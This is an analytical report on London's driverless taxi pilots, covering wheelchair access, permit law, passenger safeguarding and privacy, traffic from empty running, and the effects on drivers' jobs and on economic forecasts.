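### Black cabs and private hire cars

Since 2000, every London black cab has had to be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair. Only about 2% of England's private hire vehicles are wheelchair accessible, according to official statistics. A driverless car without a ramp is therefore less accessible than a black cab, but no less accessible than nearly every Uber.

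Wheelchair users could still face longer waits for a black cab if cheap driverless rides took enough of the trade's business. London's black cab fleet had already shrunk by about a third in the decade to 2024, and driverless competition could speed up the decline. Bokhari called the new services a potential "massive threat" to the trade. Nobody knows yet how large the effect on wheelchair users would be, and 15 cars would hardly cause it, but the risk is a reason to look at the whole taxi market as fleets grow.

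The London Assembly Transport Committee found in October 2026 that the vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible. It added that companies proposed to run them with nobody on board to help older or disabled people get in and out safely.

In June 2025 Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords whether the first vehicles would have ramps and audio and visual announcements from the start. She feared that manufacturers would otherwise have to add them later, at greater cost and with worse results. The minister replied that the first services would probably use the same sorts of vehicle as existing taxis and private hire services, with more accessible designs to follow in the medium term, according to Westminster Brief's *Self-driving Vehicles* (2025). He did not distinguish between the two trades' vehicles. Wheelchair users could have ridden in all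 the first vehicles if companies had chosen ones like London's taxis, but Wayve and Waymo chose cars like those used for private hire.

The minister argued that this was acceptable because converting an existing electric car is quicker than designing an accessible vehicle and getting it approved. But Brinton's worry has a precedent. The transport research company TRL notes in *Impact of Automated Transport on Disabled People* that the designers of electric car charging stations gave too little thought to disabled drivers, and that expensive alterations followed. TRL warns that accessibility often becomes a lower priority when companies want to deploy a technology quickly and earn a return.

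### What the law requires

Under section 87 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as passed, the Transport Secretary must consider, before granting a permit, how far it is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide self-driving services for older or disabled passengers. The Transport Secretary must also require every permit holder to publish reports on its services, including what it does to meet those passengers' needs and to safeguard passengers generally.

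The first duty concerns what officials can learn from a service, and they could learn a good deal from one that serves wheelchair users badly. Public bodies also have a general duty under equality law to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. Neither duty requires the Transport Secretary to refuse a permit for a fleet without ramps.

The Department for Transport asks for more in its guidance. Each applicant must submit an accessibility plan that covers:

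- how disabled people can book;
- how they can contact the operator during the journey;
- how passengers with limited mobility get in and out, including in an emergency;
- what provision there is for assistance dogs.

The company should also record and investigate every problem that a disabled passenger raises about these matters.

However, the guidance does not require any share of the fleet to be wheelchair accessible. A company could apply with 20 ordinary cars and describe other ways of helping disabled people, such as a voice that guides blind passengers to the door. The company also doesn't have to put an attendant on board. In the Lords, the minister said it would be "counterproductive" to write detailed requirements into regulations for new services. That is a reasonable argument against specifying the exact design of a ramp, but a weaker one against requiring a minimum number of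 accessible vehicles, since companies could still choose the design.

DVSA could fill the gap with a permit condition, or TfL could refuse consent unless the application included, say, five accessible vehicles in a fleet of 30. TaxiPoint's *TfL insists autonomous vehicle rules must protect blind and partially sighted passengers* reports that TfL wants accessibility to be central to the new services.

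There may be another gap in the law on assistance dogs and help from drivers. Under the Equality Act 2010, taxi and private hire drivers must carry assistance dogs and give disabled passengers reasonable help, at no extra charge. These duties appear not to apply to a driverless car, because it has no driver to owe them and its permit exempts it from taxi and private hire law. Other parts of equality law may help, but no court has decided how they apply to driverless taxis. A driverless car removes the risk of a driver refusing to stop for a guide dog, but its owner could still ban dogs or charge a fee for cleaning up their hair. Williams was unsure whether there would be any system to guarantee that the cars accept guide dogs. A permit condition could settle the matter.

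### The advisory panel and the published reports

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles set up an Accessibility Advisory Panel to give feedback on the permit scheme. The panel's first tasks are to help with accessibility guidance for the pilots, identify good practice, and oversee guidance on what permit holders should report. DPTAC, the government's existing advisory committee on disabled people's transport, has also advised on the pilots.

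The new panel can recommend changes but cannot block a permit. It was due to start meeting in spring 2026, about when applications opened. In April the Department for Transport was still promising detailed guidance on good practice. Companies had chosen their first cars long before the spring, so the panel is more likely to influence the second generation of vehicles, though it could improve the apps, customer support and staff training for the first.

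Respondents to the consultation wanted the published reports to include waiting times, complaints, the number of trips that use a ramp or lift, and how often automatic ramps work. One council said the reports must go beyond a "compliance checklist". The government has suggested an annual report covering safety incidents, complaints by type, and the numbers of vehicles, miles and journeys.

If reports were annual, officials and TfL might have to consider renewing a 12-month permit before the first report existed, because the company has to apply for renewal within ten months to keep the protection against delay. Quarterly reports would avoid this.

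### What disability organisations and operators told London

The London Assembly Transport Committee heard from disability organisations and operators on 24 June 2026. Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an automated summary of the hearing that misattributes some statements, reports that Transport for All and the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers both thought self-driving vehicles could give disabled people more independence. They said this would happen only if companies designed the vehicles and the whole service to be inclusive from the start. They asked for automatic ramps, wheelchair restraints and handholds that disabled people can use.

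They also wanted disabled people to help design and test the services. Some operators were already consulting a range of users, but there was no standard practice. The hearing was told that TfL had done little to involve disability groups, although the deputy mayor, Seb Dance, had agreed in March that "full and proper engagement" was essential.

Operators have mostly responded by pointing to the passengers their cars already suit. According to Giles, companies publicise the benefits for disabled people, including those who are blind or partially sighted. These benefits are real, but they do not help wheelchair users who can't get into the car. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, said he visited driverless research laboratories in Bristol and was surprised how little thought had gone into how a wheelchair would get in.

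TRL's *The impact of automated transport on disabled people* reports interviews with 28 people from industry and disability organisations, who supported the goal of accessible vehicles. TRL cautions that such a small sample may not represent the wider industry. Supporting the goal also does not commit a company to paying for ramps.

Williams and Wilk object more broadly that the cars distract from the need for accessible buses and trains. Williams calls this the "disability diversion", in which supporters of a technology answer criticism by saying it will rescue disabled people. The objection is strong if ministers use robotaxis as an excuse to delay installing lifts at stations. But Williams accepts that some disabled people would need taxis even with good public transport, because they would still have to get to the station or bus stop.

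Driverless cars also affect disabled people outside them. Wilk said driverless systems often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. This could be dangerous because the software uses an object's type to predict how it will move, and a wheelchair, unlike a bicycle, can turn on the spot. He gave no error rate, but his claim is a reason for the VCA to test for this mistake and publish the results.

### Assault, coercion and illness

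Some risks to personal safety come from the driver, and a driverless vehicle removes them. Uber's first American safety report counted 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault in 2017 and 2018, over about 2.3 billion trips. Drivers were the accused in a little over half of these, or roughly one report against a driver for every 700,000 trips. Many victims never report an assault, so the true rate was higher. Women who use Waymo in American cities have often told journalists that they feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Women who disliked the idea would have been less likely to ride, so these interviews are poor evidence of what most women think.

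Other risks remain or grow. Those that respondents raised with the Department for Transport include harassment, human trafficking, attacks from outside the vehicle, strangers getting into someone else's car, and passengers being left stranded. Sharing a car with people on a different booking would be a particular concern, because no member of staff would be present.

A driverless car also has to stop for anyone who stands in front of it. In San Francisco in 2024, men blocked a Waymo car this way while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still to avoid hitting them, which left her stuck. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or shouted at them.

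Coercion is harder to detect because the victim may not ask for help. Many councils train taxi drivers to recognise signs of exploitation, such as a frightened girl travelling with an older man, or a child carrying drugs for a "county lines" gang that supplies smaller towns. One council asked how anyone would spot these signs without a driver. Taxi drivers have also taken part in the sexual exploitation of children, which Baroness Casey's national audit covered. The government accepted the audit's recommendations. Removing the driver therefore removes both a possible abuser and a possible witness. The government has promised that the permit scheme will not become a safeguarding loophole.

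In a medical emergency, a driver may notice that a passenger has stopped talking and slumped against the window, and can head for a hospital. An unconscious passenger cannot press a button to call for help. The department expects the operator to detect such problems but sets no time limit for doing so. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard no convincing proposals for dealing with assault, coercion or medical emergencies.

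### Children travelling alone

The department asks companies to consider limits and safeguards for children but sets no minimum age. DVSA would have to judge each company's policy. Since 2025, Waymo has offered accounts in Phoenix for passengers aged 14 to 17, linked to a parent's account. A British company could propose something similar, or carry children only when they are with an adult.

An age limit is hard to enforce. A parent could order a car on an adult account and put a nine-year-old in it, and the company would detect this only through a camera or a member of staff. It would then need to decide what to do with the child, since stopping at the roadside could be more dangerous than finishing the trip. Respondents also raised the possibility that a child could be left behind in the car, and asked about child seats and their anchor points.

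### Cameras, panic buttons and remote staff

The Department for Transport requires safeguards inside the passenger compartment, "such as CCTV or other monitoring processes". Passengers must also have safety information and a way to get help remotely. Panic buttons are optional, but a company could cite them as evidence of good safeguarding.

A panic button helps someone who is conscious and able to reach it. A recording may deter an attacker and help the police afterwards, but it won't interrupt an assault unless somebody is watching or software raises an alarm. One emergency service respondent wanted control rooms to watch live pictures. The department does not require this, and one person could not watch hundreds of cars attentively. The department also sets no maximum time for answering a passenger's call, although if the first pilot has a panic button, how fast staff answer it will matter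 more than its presence.

The staff who answer may have passed less thorough checks than a taxi driver.

| Role | Criminal record check during the pilots |
|---|---|
| Taxi or private hire driver | Enhanced, including lists of people barred from working with vulnerable groups |
| Assistant travelling in a driverless car | Government still exploring checks above the basic level |
| Remote assistant or customer service agent | Basic check considered reasonable at first |

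In the consultation, 88% of the 139 people who answered wanted passenger assistants to face the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. A private hire operator thought full criminal record and medical checks for all customer service staff would be disproportionate. The government's lighter approach to remote staff is defensible because they cannot touch a passenger and their employer would typically record their conversations. But remote staff may talk to a child alone in a car, or see that a drunk passenger is about to get out in an unfamiliar place. The government is considering whether to make them eligible for enhanced checks.

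### The privacy cost

Cameras that can detect an assault can also record a private phone call, a couple's argument or a visit to an abortion clinic. The app also has the passenger's name and destination. Black cabs may have cameras too, but passengers can still hail one and pay in cash, whereas a driverless taxi will usually require an account.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, regards processing personal data in automated vehicles as high risk. The department strongly advises companies to consider their legal duty to assess the effect on people's privacy before they start. If they cannot reduce a high risk, they may have to consult the regulator. They should also consider whether they will send personal data abroad, which matters for Waymo and Baidu.

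Operators assured the London Assembly that they would comply with data protection law, anonymise data where possible and delete it soon, according to Open Council Network. The department requires records of safety incidents to be kept for at least three years, and victims should be able to see the data as far as the law allows. The department sets no retention period for footage of ordinary journeys.

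Deleting in-car video quickly protects the privacy of the thousands of passengers who have no incident to report. But a passenger who reports an assault two months after a journey may find that the company has already deleted the video because nobody had marked the journey as an incident. Keeping all footage for months would preserve such evidence, but it would also expose other passengers to leaks and snooping. One compromise would be to encrypt the footage, keep it for a fixed period and let staff open it only after a complaint or a police request. A private hire operator asked in the consultation for national standards on in-car video. Without them, each company will set its own rules, and passengers will have to look them up in its privacy policy.

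## Traffic, drivers' jobs and economic gain

With self-driving taxis, companies employ fewer drivers, which lowers the cost of providing a ride but also changes the help a passenger gets. If companies pass the saving on through lower fares, people will take more rides, which could slow London's traffic. Otherwise, the companies' profits will rise.

### How driverless taxis could add traffic

A taxi takes up road space without carrying anyone while it travels to its next passenger or cruises between bookings. Britain has no driverless fleet to measure, so the most useful evidence on empty running comes from Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers in the United States.

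| Where and when | How researchers measured it | Share of miles without a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2016 | A researcher drove for Uber and Lyft and logged 416 rides | At least 41% |
| Six American city regions, 2018 | Consultants analysed a month of Uber's and Lyft's records | 38% to 46% |
| California, 2018 | The state's air quality regulator analysed company records | About 39% |

The figures are very similar, although the consultants were working for Uber and Lyft and the Denver figure comes from a single driver. If 40% of a car's miles are empty, it drives about 67 empty miles for every 100 miles with a passenger.

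A driverless fleet could drive fewer or more miles without passengers than human-driven taxis do. Its cars don't commute from a driver's home, and one computer can send the nearest car to each customer. But the cars have to return to a depot for charging and cleaning, and if three companies split London's demand, each will have fewer cars near any given passenger.

Companies may also have less reason than drivers to park between fares, because a driver who circles the block pays for the energy and gets tired. Adam Millard-Ball, an American transport researcher, estimated in 2019 that a self-driving car could cruise for about 50 cents an hour, which is cheaper than parking in most city centres. In his simulation, 2,000 cars doing this slowed traffic in central San Francisco to less than 2 miles per hour. He was modelling private cars waiting for their owners, who benefit if the cars move slowly.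 A taxi company would cruise less, because a jam would also delay its paying customers. London's Congestion Charge would hardly discourage cruising, since it is a flat daily fee that doesn't rise with mileage.

British traffic authorities raised the same worry in the Department for Transport's consultation, asking where the cars would wait between rides and how far they would drive empty. One council feared that empty cars would slow its buses, because all licensed vehicles in its city can use the bus lanes. London lets black cabs use most bus lanes but keeps private hire vehicles out. A car with a passenger permit does not legally count as a taxi, so it should not automatically get the same access as a black cab.

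The effect on traffic also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. Alejandro Henao, the researcher who drove in Denver, and his colleague Wesley Marshall asked 311 of his passengers. About a third said they would have walked, cycled or taken public transport, and 12% said they would not have made the trip. Taking into account those answers and the miles Henao drove without a passenger, they estimated that the rides produced 83.5% more vehicle mileage than there would have been without Uber and Lyft.

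The next table shows why it matters so much how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. It assumes a 10-mile ride and a car that drives 40% of its miles empty.

| What would have happened otherwise | Vehicle miles avoided | Vehicle miles driven | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger takes an Uber that runs empty just as often | 16.7 | 16.7 | None |
| The passenger drives their own car | 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 more |
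| The passenger takes the Tube or stays at home | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 more |
| Two people drive separately, but now share a robotaxi that makes a 2-mile detour | 20 | 20 | None |

Even the shared ride only breaks even. London is particularly exposed to the third case, because people already make more than 60% of trips there on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The Mayor wants to raise that share to 80% by 2041 and cut traffic by up to 15%. CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* reports that more self-driving cars could work against both aims, though Thomas Ableman, the former director, thought they could contribute to the Mayor's strategy under the right rules. Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, recalls that in 2018 Westminster City Council called automated vehicles the "greatest challenge" facing the draft strategy, because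 they were likely to increase driving and take passengers from buses.

A large ride-hailing fleet can slow traffic in a dense city, as it appears to have done in San Francisco. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues combined 2016 data on Uber and Lyft trips there with measured traffic speeds and a model of the city's travel. Weekday delays grew by 62% between 2010 and 2016. The researchers estimated that population and job growth would have raised delays by only 22% without Uber and Lyft. Consultants hired by the two companies found that Uber and Lyft cars made up 1% to 3% of traffic across most of the wider regions they studied, but about 13% in San Francisco. A national or even a London-wide average could therefore hide serious congestion in the West End.

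Hesitant driving could make each car more disruptive than its mileage suggests. The London Assembly Transport Committee linked it to congestion as well as road danger, and Wolmar's test car stalled in a single-lane street. If such a street carries 600 vehicles an hour, a car that stops for 30 seconds holds up about five of them. If one is a bus carrying 60 people, its passengers lose a combined half an hour.

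Stopping at the kerb causes similar trouble. According to the *Washington Post*, Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, or only about two for each of the roughly 300 cars it had there. Human drivers also stop where they shouldn't, but a robotaxi has to stop for every customer, often on a street with no free space, and cannot ask a passenger to get out at a red light.

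### How they could reduce it

TfL's Christina Calderato made the main opposing argument in June 2025. She said that if people no longer needed to own a car, shared fleets could make the trips that have to be made by car and help reduce traffic. She added that this had to be "done in the right way", or the fleets would add vehicles to the road. Lewis also reports that she confirmed trips in automated cars would count towards the 20% of trips that the Mayor's target leaves for cars.

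People might drive less if they used driverless taxis instead of owning cars. A car owner has already paid for the car, so each extra drive seems cheap, while someone who pays by the ride may walk to the shops instead. The evidence from ride-hailing is discouraging, however. Jacob Ward and colleagues compared American urban areas before and after Uber and Lyft arrived, and found in 2021 that vehicle ownership rose by 0.7% on average. Some of the extra cars may have belonged to people who began driving for Uber or Lyft, which would not happen with a driverless fleet.

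In simulations, self-driving taxis reduce the number of cars needed but increase the total distance driven. In 2015 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, simulated a day of travel in Lisbon with self-driving taxis replacing every private car and bus. With shared rides and a working metro, the city needed only about a tenth as many cars, but the total distance driven rose by 6%. With no sharing and no metro, it rose by 89%. In a 2014 simulation of an invented city, Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman found that each self-driving taxi could replace about 11 private cars while adding around 10% to the distance travelled.

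These simulated fleets drove far fewer empty miles than the real Uber and Lyft cars. The researchers assumed a single fleet, many customers close together and a computer that received every request. London would have competing fleets and, at first, few cars. The simulations are better evidence that driverless taxis could free parking space than that they would shorten traffic queues.

Sharing makes the biggest difference in Lisbon, but passengers have to be willing to share a driverless vehicle with strangers. Some would probably need a large discount to do so. The Regulatory Policy Committee told the department to justify its expectation that the permits would increase vehicle sharing.

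Links to stations are a more promising use in outer London. If a commuter who normally drives 12 miles into the city takes a robotaxi 2 miles to a station instead, the robotaxi would drive about 3.3 miles, including empty running, and total driving would fall by 8.7 miles. If the commuter previously took a bus to the station, the robotaxi would add 3.3 miles. TfL could encourage the first kind of trip through the service areas and pick-up points it negotiates, but it could hardly prevent the second.

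Software could also help traffic flow. The Mayor's 2018 strategy suggested that automated vehicles could leave smaller gaps, avoid congested routes and pull away from junctions together. According to Lewis, the Transport Committee heard that year that some of these benefits would require a very high number of automated vehicles on the road. A fleet of 15, or even 1,500, would still share the road with cars driven by people. High-occupancy vehicles would help sooner, but only if they attracted passengers, which Scotland's self-driving bus failed to do.

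### Whether British data would show the effect

The Department for Transport tells permit holders to monitor their journey mileage and their "dead" mileage, which includes empty trips to and from passengers, and trips to start or finish a service. The definition does not mention cars that cruise while they wait for a booking. In the American study of six regions, cars drove about a third of their miles while cruising and only about a tenth on the way to a pick-up. A company that left cruising out of its figures could look much more efficient than it was.

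A duty to monitor is also weaker than a duty to report. The department's list of data to send to DVSA includes where journeys start and finish, routes, schedules, failed journeys and performance against targets. It does not include dead mileage, although DVSA can ask for more data. If officials knew which car made each journey, they could estimate the shortest distance between one drop-off and the next pick-up, but they would miss any circling in between.

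California requires driverless taxi companies to report separate mileage figures for driving while waiting, on the way to a passenger and with a passenger on board. TfL could ask a company to promise the same breakdown in its application. TfL would also need to know when and where the empty miles occurred, since 1,000 empty miles at night in Croydon matter less than 1,000 in Soho on a Friday evening.

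### What drivers stand to lose

London has more than 100,000 licensed private hire drivers and roughly 17,000 black cab drivers. The IWGB puts the number of drivers nationwide at 300,000, while the trade magazine PHTM gives a figure of more than 380,000, which includes traditional cab drivers. Many drivers work part-time or for several apps, so neither figure is a count of full-time jobs.

The union wants TfL to stop the rollout. It argues that companies are already planning for drivers to lose their work, citing Uber's £10 billion commitment to driverless cars. It also says drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. The union warns that driverless cars will destroy "100,000s" of jobs, which would require them to replace nearly every private hire driver in the country, or many other drivers as well. Uber's investment shows that the company wants to replace a lot of drivers,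 but not how many it can replace or how soon.

GMB, another union with private hire members, has asked for a plan to retrain and redeploy drivers, not for a ban. In GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'* (12 October 2026), its organiser Matthew Wright urged the department and TfL to start work before the vehicles are deployed. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, took a position between the two unions. She wanted a more considered approach to protecting livelihoods, and said London must be prepared to refuse the cars if it could not meet everyone's needs.

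The London Assembly Transport Committee uses "fair transition" to mean planned, funded support for drivers, so that they do not bear the cost of the change alone. Highways News' *Robotaxis* reports that an Assembly member had earlier asked the Mayor to have his AI taskforce, or a parallel group, study the risks to drivers and draw up a safeguarding plan.

Such a plan would be harder to design than one for a closing factory. About 84% of taxi and private hire drivers are self-employed, according to the options assessment that the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed. Uber's drivers have been entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, but only employees can claim statutory redundancy pay. A driver who lost their bookings would normally get nothing, and might still be paying for an electric car bought to meet TfL's rules. Black cab drivers have also spent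 years learning London's streets for their licence.

Self-driving taxis might reduce drivers' earnings without causing sudden job losses. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found in 2018 that when Uber entered American cities, conventional taxi drivers remained, but their earnings fell by about 10% on average. A support scheme that helped only drivers who gave up their licences would miss those who stayed and worked longer hours for the same money. Officials would need to track hourly earnings as well as the number of drivers.

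The black cab trade is less united about the threat. The Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association said in 2025 that there was "no chance" of driverless cabs encroaching on its business, because passengers like human drivers and feel safer with them. Many Londoners say they would avoid a robotaxi. But the number of black cabs was already falling, and the Centre for London, a think tank, has projected that none will be left by 2045 if the decline continues at the current rate. Lewis reports both claims. The projection does not predict the effect of driverless cars, but it shows that the trade has little business to lose.

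### Whether new work would replace the old

The Department for Transport replied in April that the pilots were unlikely to have a significant impact on existing drivers because they would be small. It expected the services to still need people to assist passengers, to test, maintain and clean vehicles, and to update software. It also promised to keep talking to unions. TaxiPoint reported that a minister had told Parliament that the pilots would be small and that their economic impact would be small at first.

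The department is right that the pilots would replace few drivers. If a driverless car can do the work of two full-time drivers because it can run day and night, 15 cars would replace 30 drivers, or about 0.03% of London's private hire workforce. A fleet of 5,000 would replace 10,000 drivers, close to a tenth of the workforce. GMB is asking for early planning for a fleet of that size, which the department's answer does not address. Planning is also easier now, while companies still need TfL's consent to start. The department suggests that licensing authorities consider how the number of vehicles would affect the existing taxi and private hire market, so TfL has official encouragement to raise the issue of drivers' livelihoods.

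techUK expects driverless cars to work alongside human drivers in a "hybrid network" and to create jobs in manufacturing, fleet maintenance and AI development. A mixed network is very likely for years. Robotaxis will have limited service areas, and people will still want help with luggage or a wheelchair. But companies will probably start with the busiest and simplest routes, which could leave drivers with more long waits and awkward trips.

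The new jobs may also go to people other than the drivers who lose work. A 55-year-old driver from Newham could retrain to clean or charge cars, but is unlikely to become a machine-learning engineer. If cleaning pays less than driving, creating one job for each one lost would still leave drivers poorer. A company that needed as many cleaners, mechanics and remote staff as it once had drivers would save little money.

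Sten Saar, who runs the motor insurer Zego, sees drivers moving from controlling vehicles to supervising them (Salisbury, 2026, *Self-driving taxis signal changing role for professional drivers*). This describes Wayve and Uber's supervised service well, but it is a poor guide to the long term because the companies want to remove the supervisor.

### Where the economic forecasts come from

When it opened applications in May 2026, the UK government linked the pilot scheme to "thousands of jobs" and "billions for the economy by 2035". A year earlier, it had put the number of jobs at 38,000. Wolmar complained that Heidi Alexander had never explained how these jobs would come about, and said that thousands of driving jobs would surely disappear.

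The number matches a market forecast from about 2020 by the Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre. The forecast valued the British market for connected and self-driving vehicles at £41.7 billion in 2035, when about 40% of new cars might be able to drive themselves. Buyers would spend most of that money on private cars, and would spend much of it on ordinary cars if the technology did not exist. The forecast covered making and selling vehicles and their technology, and did not estimate lost driving jobs or the effects of a few robotaxi pilots.

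The same government announcement includes a more relevant forecast from the SMMT, which estimates that automated passenger services could be a market worth £3.7 billion a year in Britain by 2040. A market's value is normally what customers spend in it. If a passenger spends £14 on a robotaxi instead of £20 on an Uber, the new market grows by £14, but total spending on rides falls by £6. The SMMT's other figure, £66 billion by 2040, covers many kinds of connected and automated vehicles and a wider range of economic benefits.

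| Claim | What it counts | Period | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 jobs ("thousands") | Jobs linked to making vehicles and their technology | By 2035 | Gross of driving jobs lost |
| £41.7 billion ("billions") | Sales of vehicles and technology | The year 2035 | Gross |
| £3.7 billion | Market for automated passenger services | Each year by 2040 | Gross |
| Minus £2.1 million | Costs and benefits of the permit scheme that officials could price | Total, in present-day value | Net, but leaves out most effects |

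The last row comes from the department's May 2025 options assessment. Officials put a monetary value on items such as the government's administration and future fees, but not on operators' profits or better value for passengers. They also recognised that existing drivers would face more competition. The Regulatory Policy Committee said officials could have tried to indicate how much this would cost small businesses already in the trade, which are mostly individual drivers.

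The committee criticised that version, not the final impact assessment of April 2026. The figure of minus £2.1 million concerns a permit scheme, not the growth of an industry, so it is not evidence for or against the forecasts of jobs and billions of pounds.

The call for evidence in the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) cites the SMMT's £66 billion figure alongside a *Telegraph* headline about "a million job losses". Britain has far fewer than a million taxi and private hire drivers, so the headline figure must include other jobs, such as driving lorries and vans. It is also a gross figure unless it accounts for new jobs.

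### One fare, with and without a driver

Forecasts of large gains and fears of large job losses often depend on the same assumption. The example below shows why, using invented amounts for a five-mile ride that costs £20 today.

| Where the fare goes | With a driver | Driverless, same fare | Driverless, cheaper fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay after costs | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Car, energy and insurance | £5 | £5 | £5 |
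| Sensors, remote staff and extra cleaning | £0 | £4 | £4 |
| Company's share | £5 | £11 | £5 |
| **Fare** | **£20** | **£20** | **£14** |

Removing the driver saves £10 but adds £4 in equipment and staff costs, which leaves £6. The company can keep the £6 or pass it on to the passenger, but the driver loses £10 either way. If the extra equipment and staff cost £10, companies would have little reason to replace drivers, and there would be none of the promised gain. Early fleets, with expensive sensors and few customers, may well be in this position.

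The country gains the full £6 if the driver quickly finds other work that pays £10 for the same time. If the new job pays £7, the gain is £3. If the driver finds no work, passengers and companies gain £6 while the driver loses £10, so the country is £4 worse off, ignoring the value of the driver's free time. Retraining drivers is therefore part of the economic case for driverless taxis as well as a matter of fairness.

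Growth in demand could protect drivers. If robotaxis took half the market, the total number of rides would have to double for human drivers to keep as many as they have now. Estimates of how much lower fares would increase demand vary widely. Peter Cohen and colleagues analysed nearly 50 million Uber sessions in American cities and found in 2016 that a 10% rise in fares reduced rides by about 4% to 6%. If cuts work the same way, a 30% cut would increase rides by only about 15%. But those fares changed from minute to minute, and people may respond more to a lasting cut. In an experiment in Cairo, Peter Christensen and Adam Osman gave some Uber customers half-price rides for three months. Those customers took more than four times as many rides, and their total travel rose by over 40%.

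London is much richer than Cairo and has better public transport, so its response would probably be smaller. If it were large enough to save drivers' jobs, though, it would put many more cars on the road. Taking the £3.7 billion forecast and the £14 fare, passengers would make about 264 million robotaxi rides a year. Two extreme cases show the range of possible effects:

- **Every ride replaces an Uber with a driver.** Traffic hardly changes, but drivers lose £2.6 billion in pay, equal to about 88,000 full-time livelihoods at £30,000 each.
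- **Every ride is an extra car journey.** No driver loses a fare, but with 40% empty running the robotaxis add about 2.2 billion vehicle miles a year. If all of them were in London, its traffic would rise by roughly a tenth.

The real result would fall somewhere between the two. Counting the full £3.7 billion as new economic activity means assuming something like the second case, and forecasters who do so have to explain where the cars will go. Driverless taxis would avoid adding to congestion only if the result were closer to the first case, or if there were a great deal of sharing.

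The same figures give a rough idea of what a fair transition might cost. A levy of 50p on each of the 264 million rides would raise £132 million a year. Divided among 88,000 drivers, that is £1,500 each, which might pay for a training course but would replace only a twentieth of a £30,000 income. If the change came slowly, fewer drivers would need help in any one year, so each could receive more.
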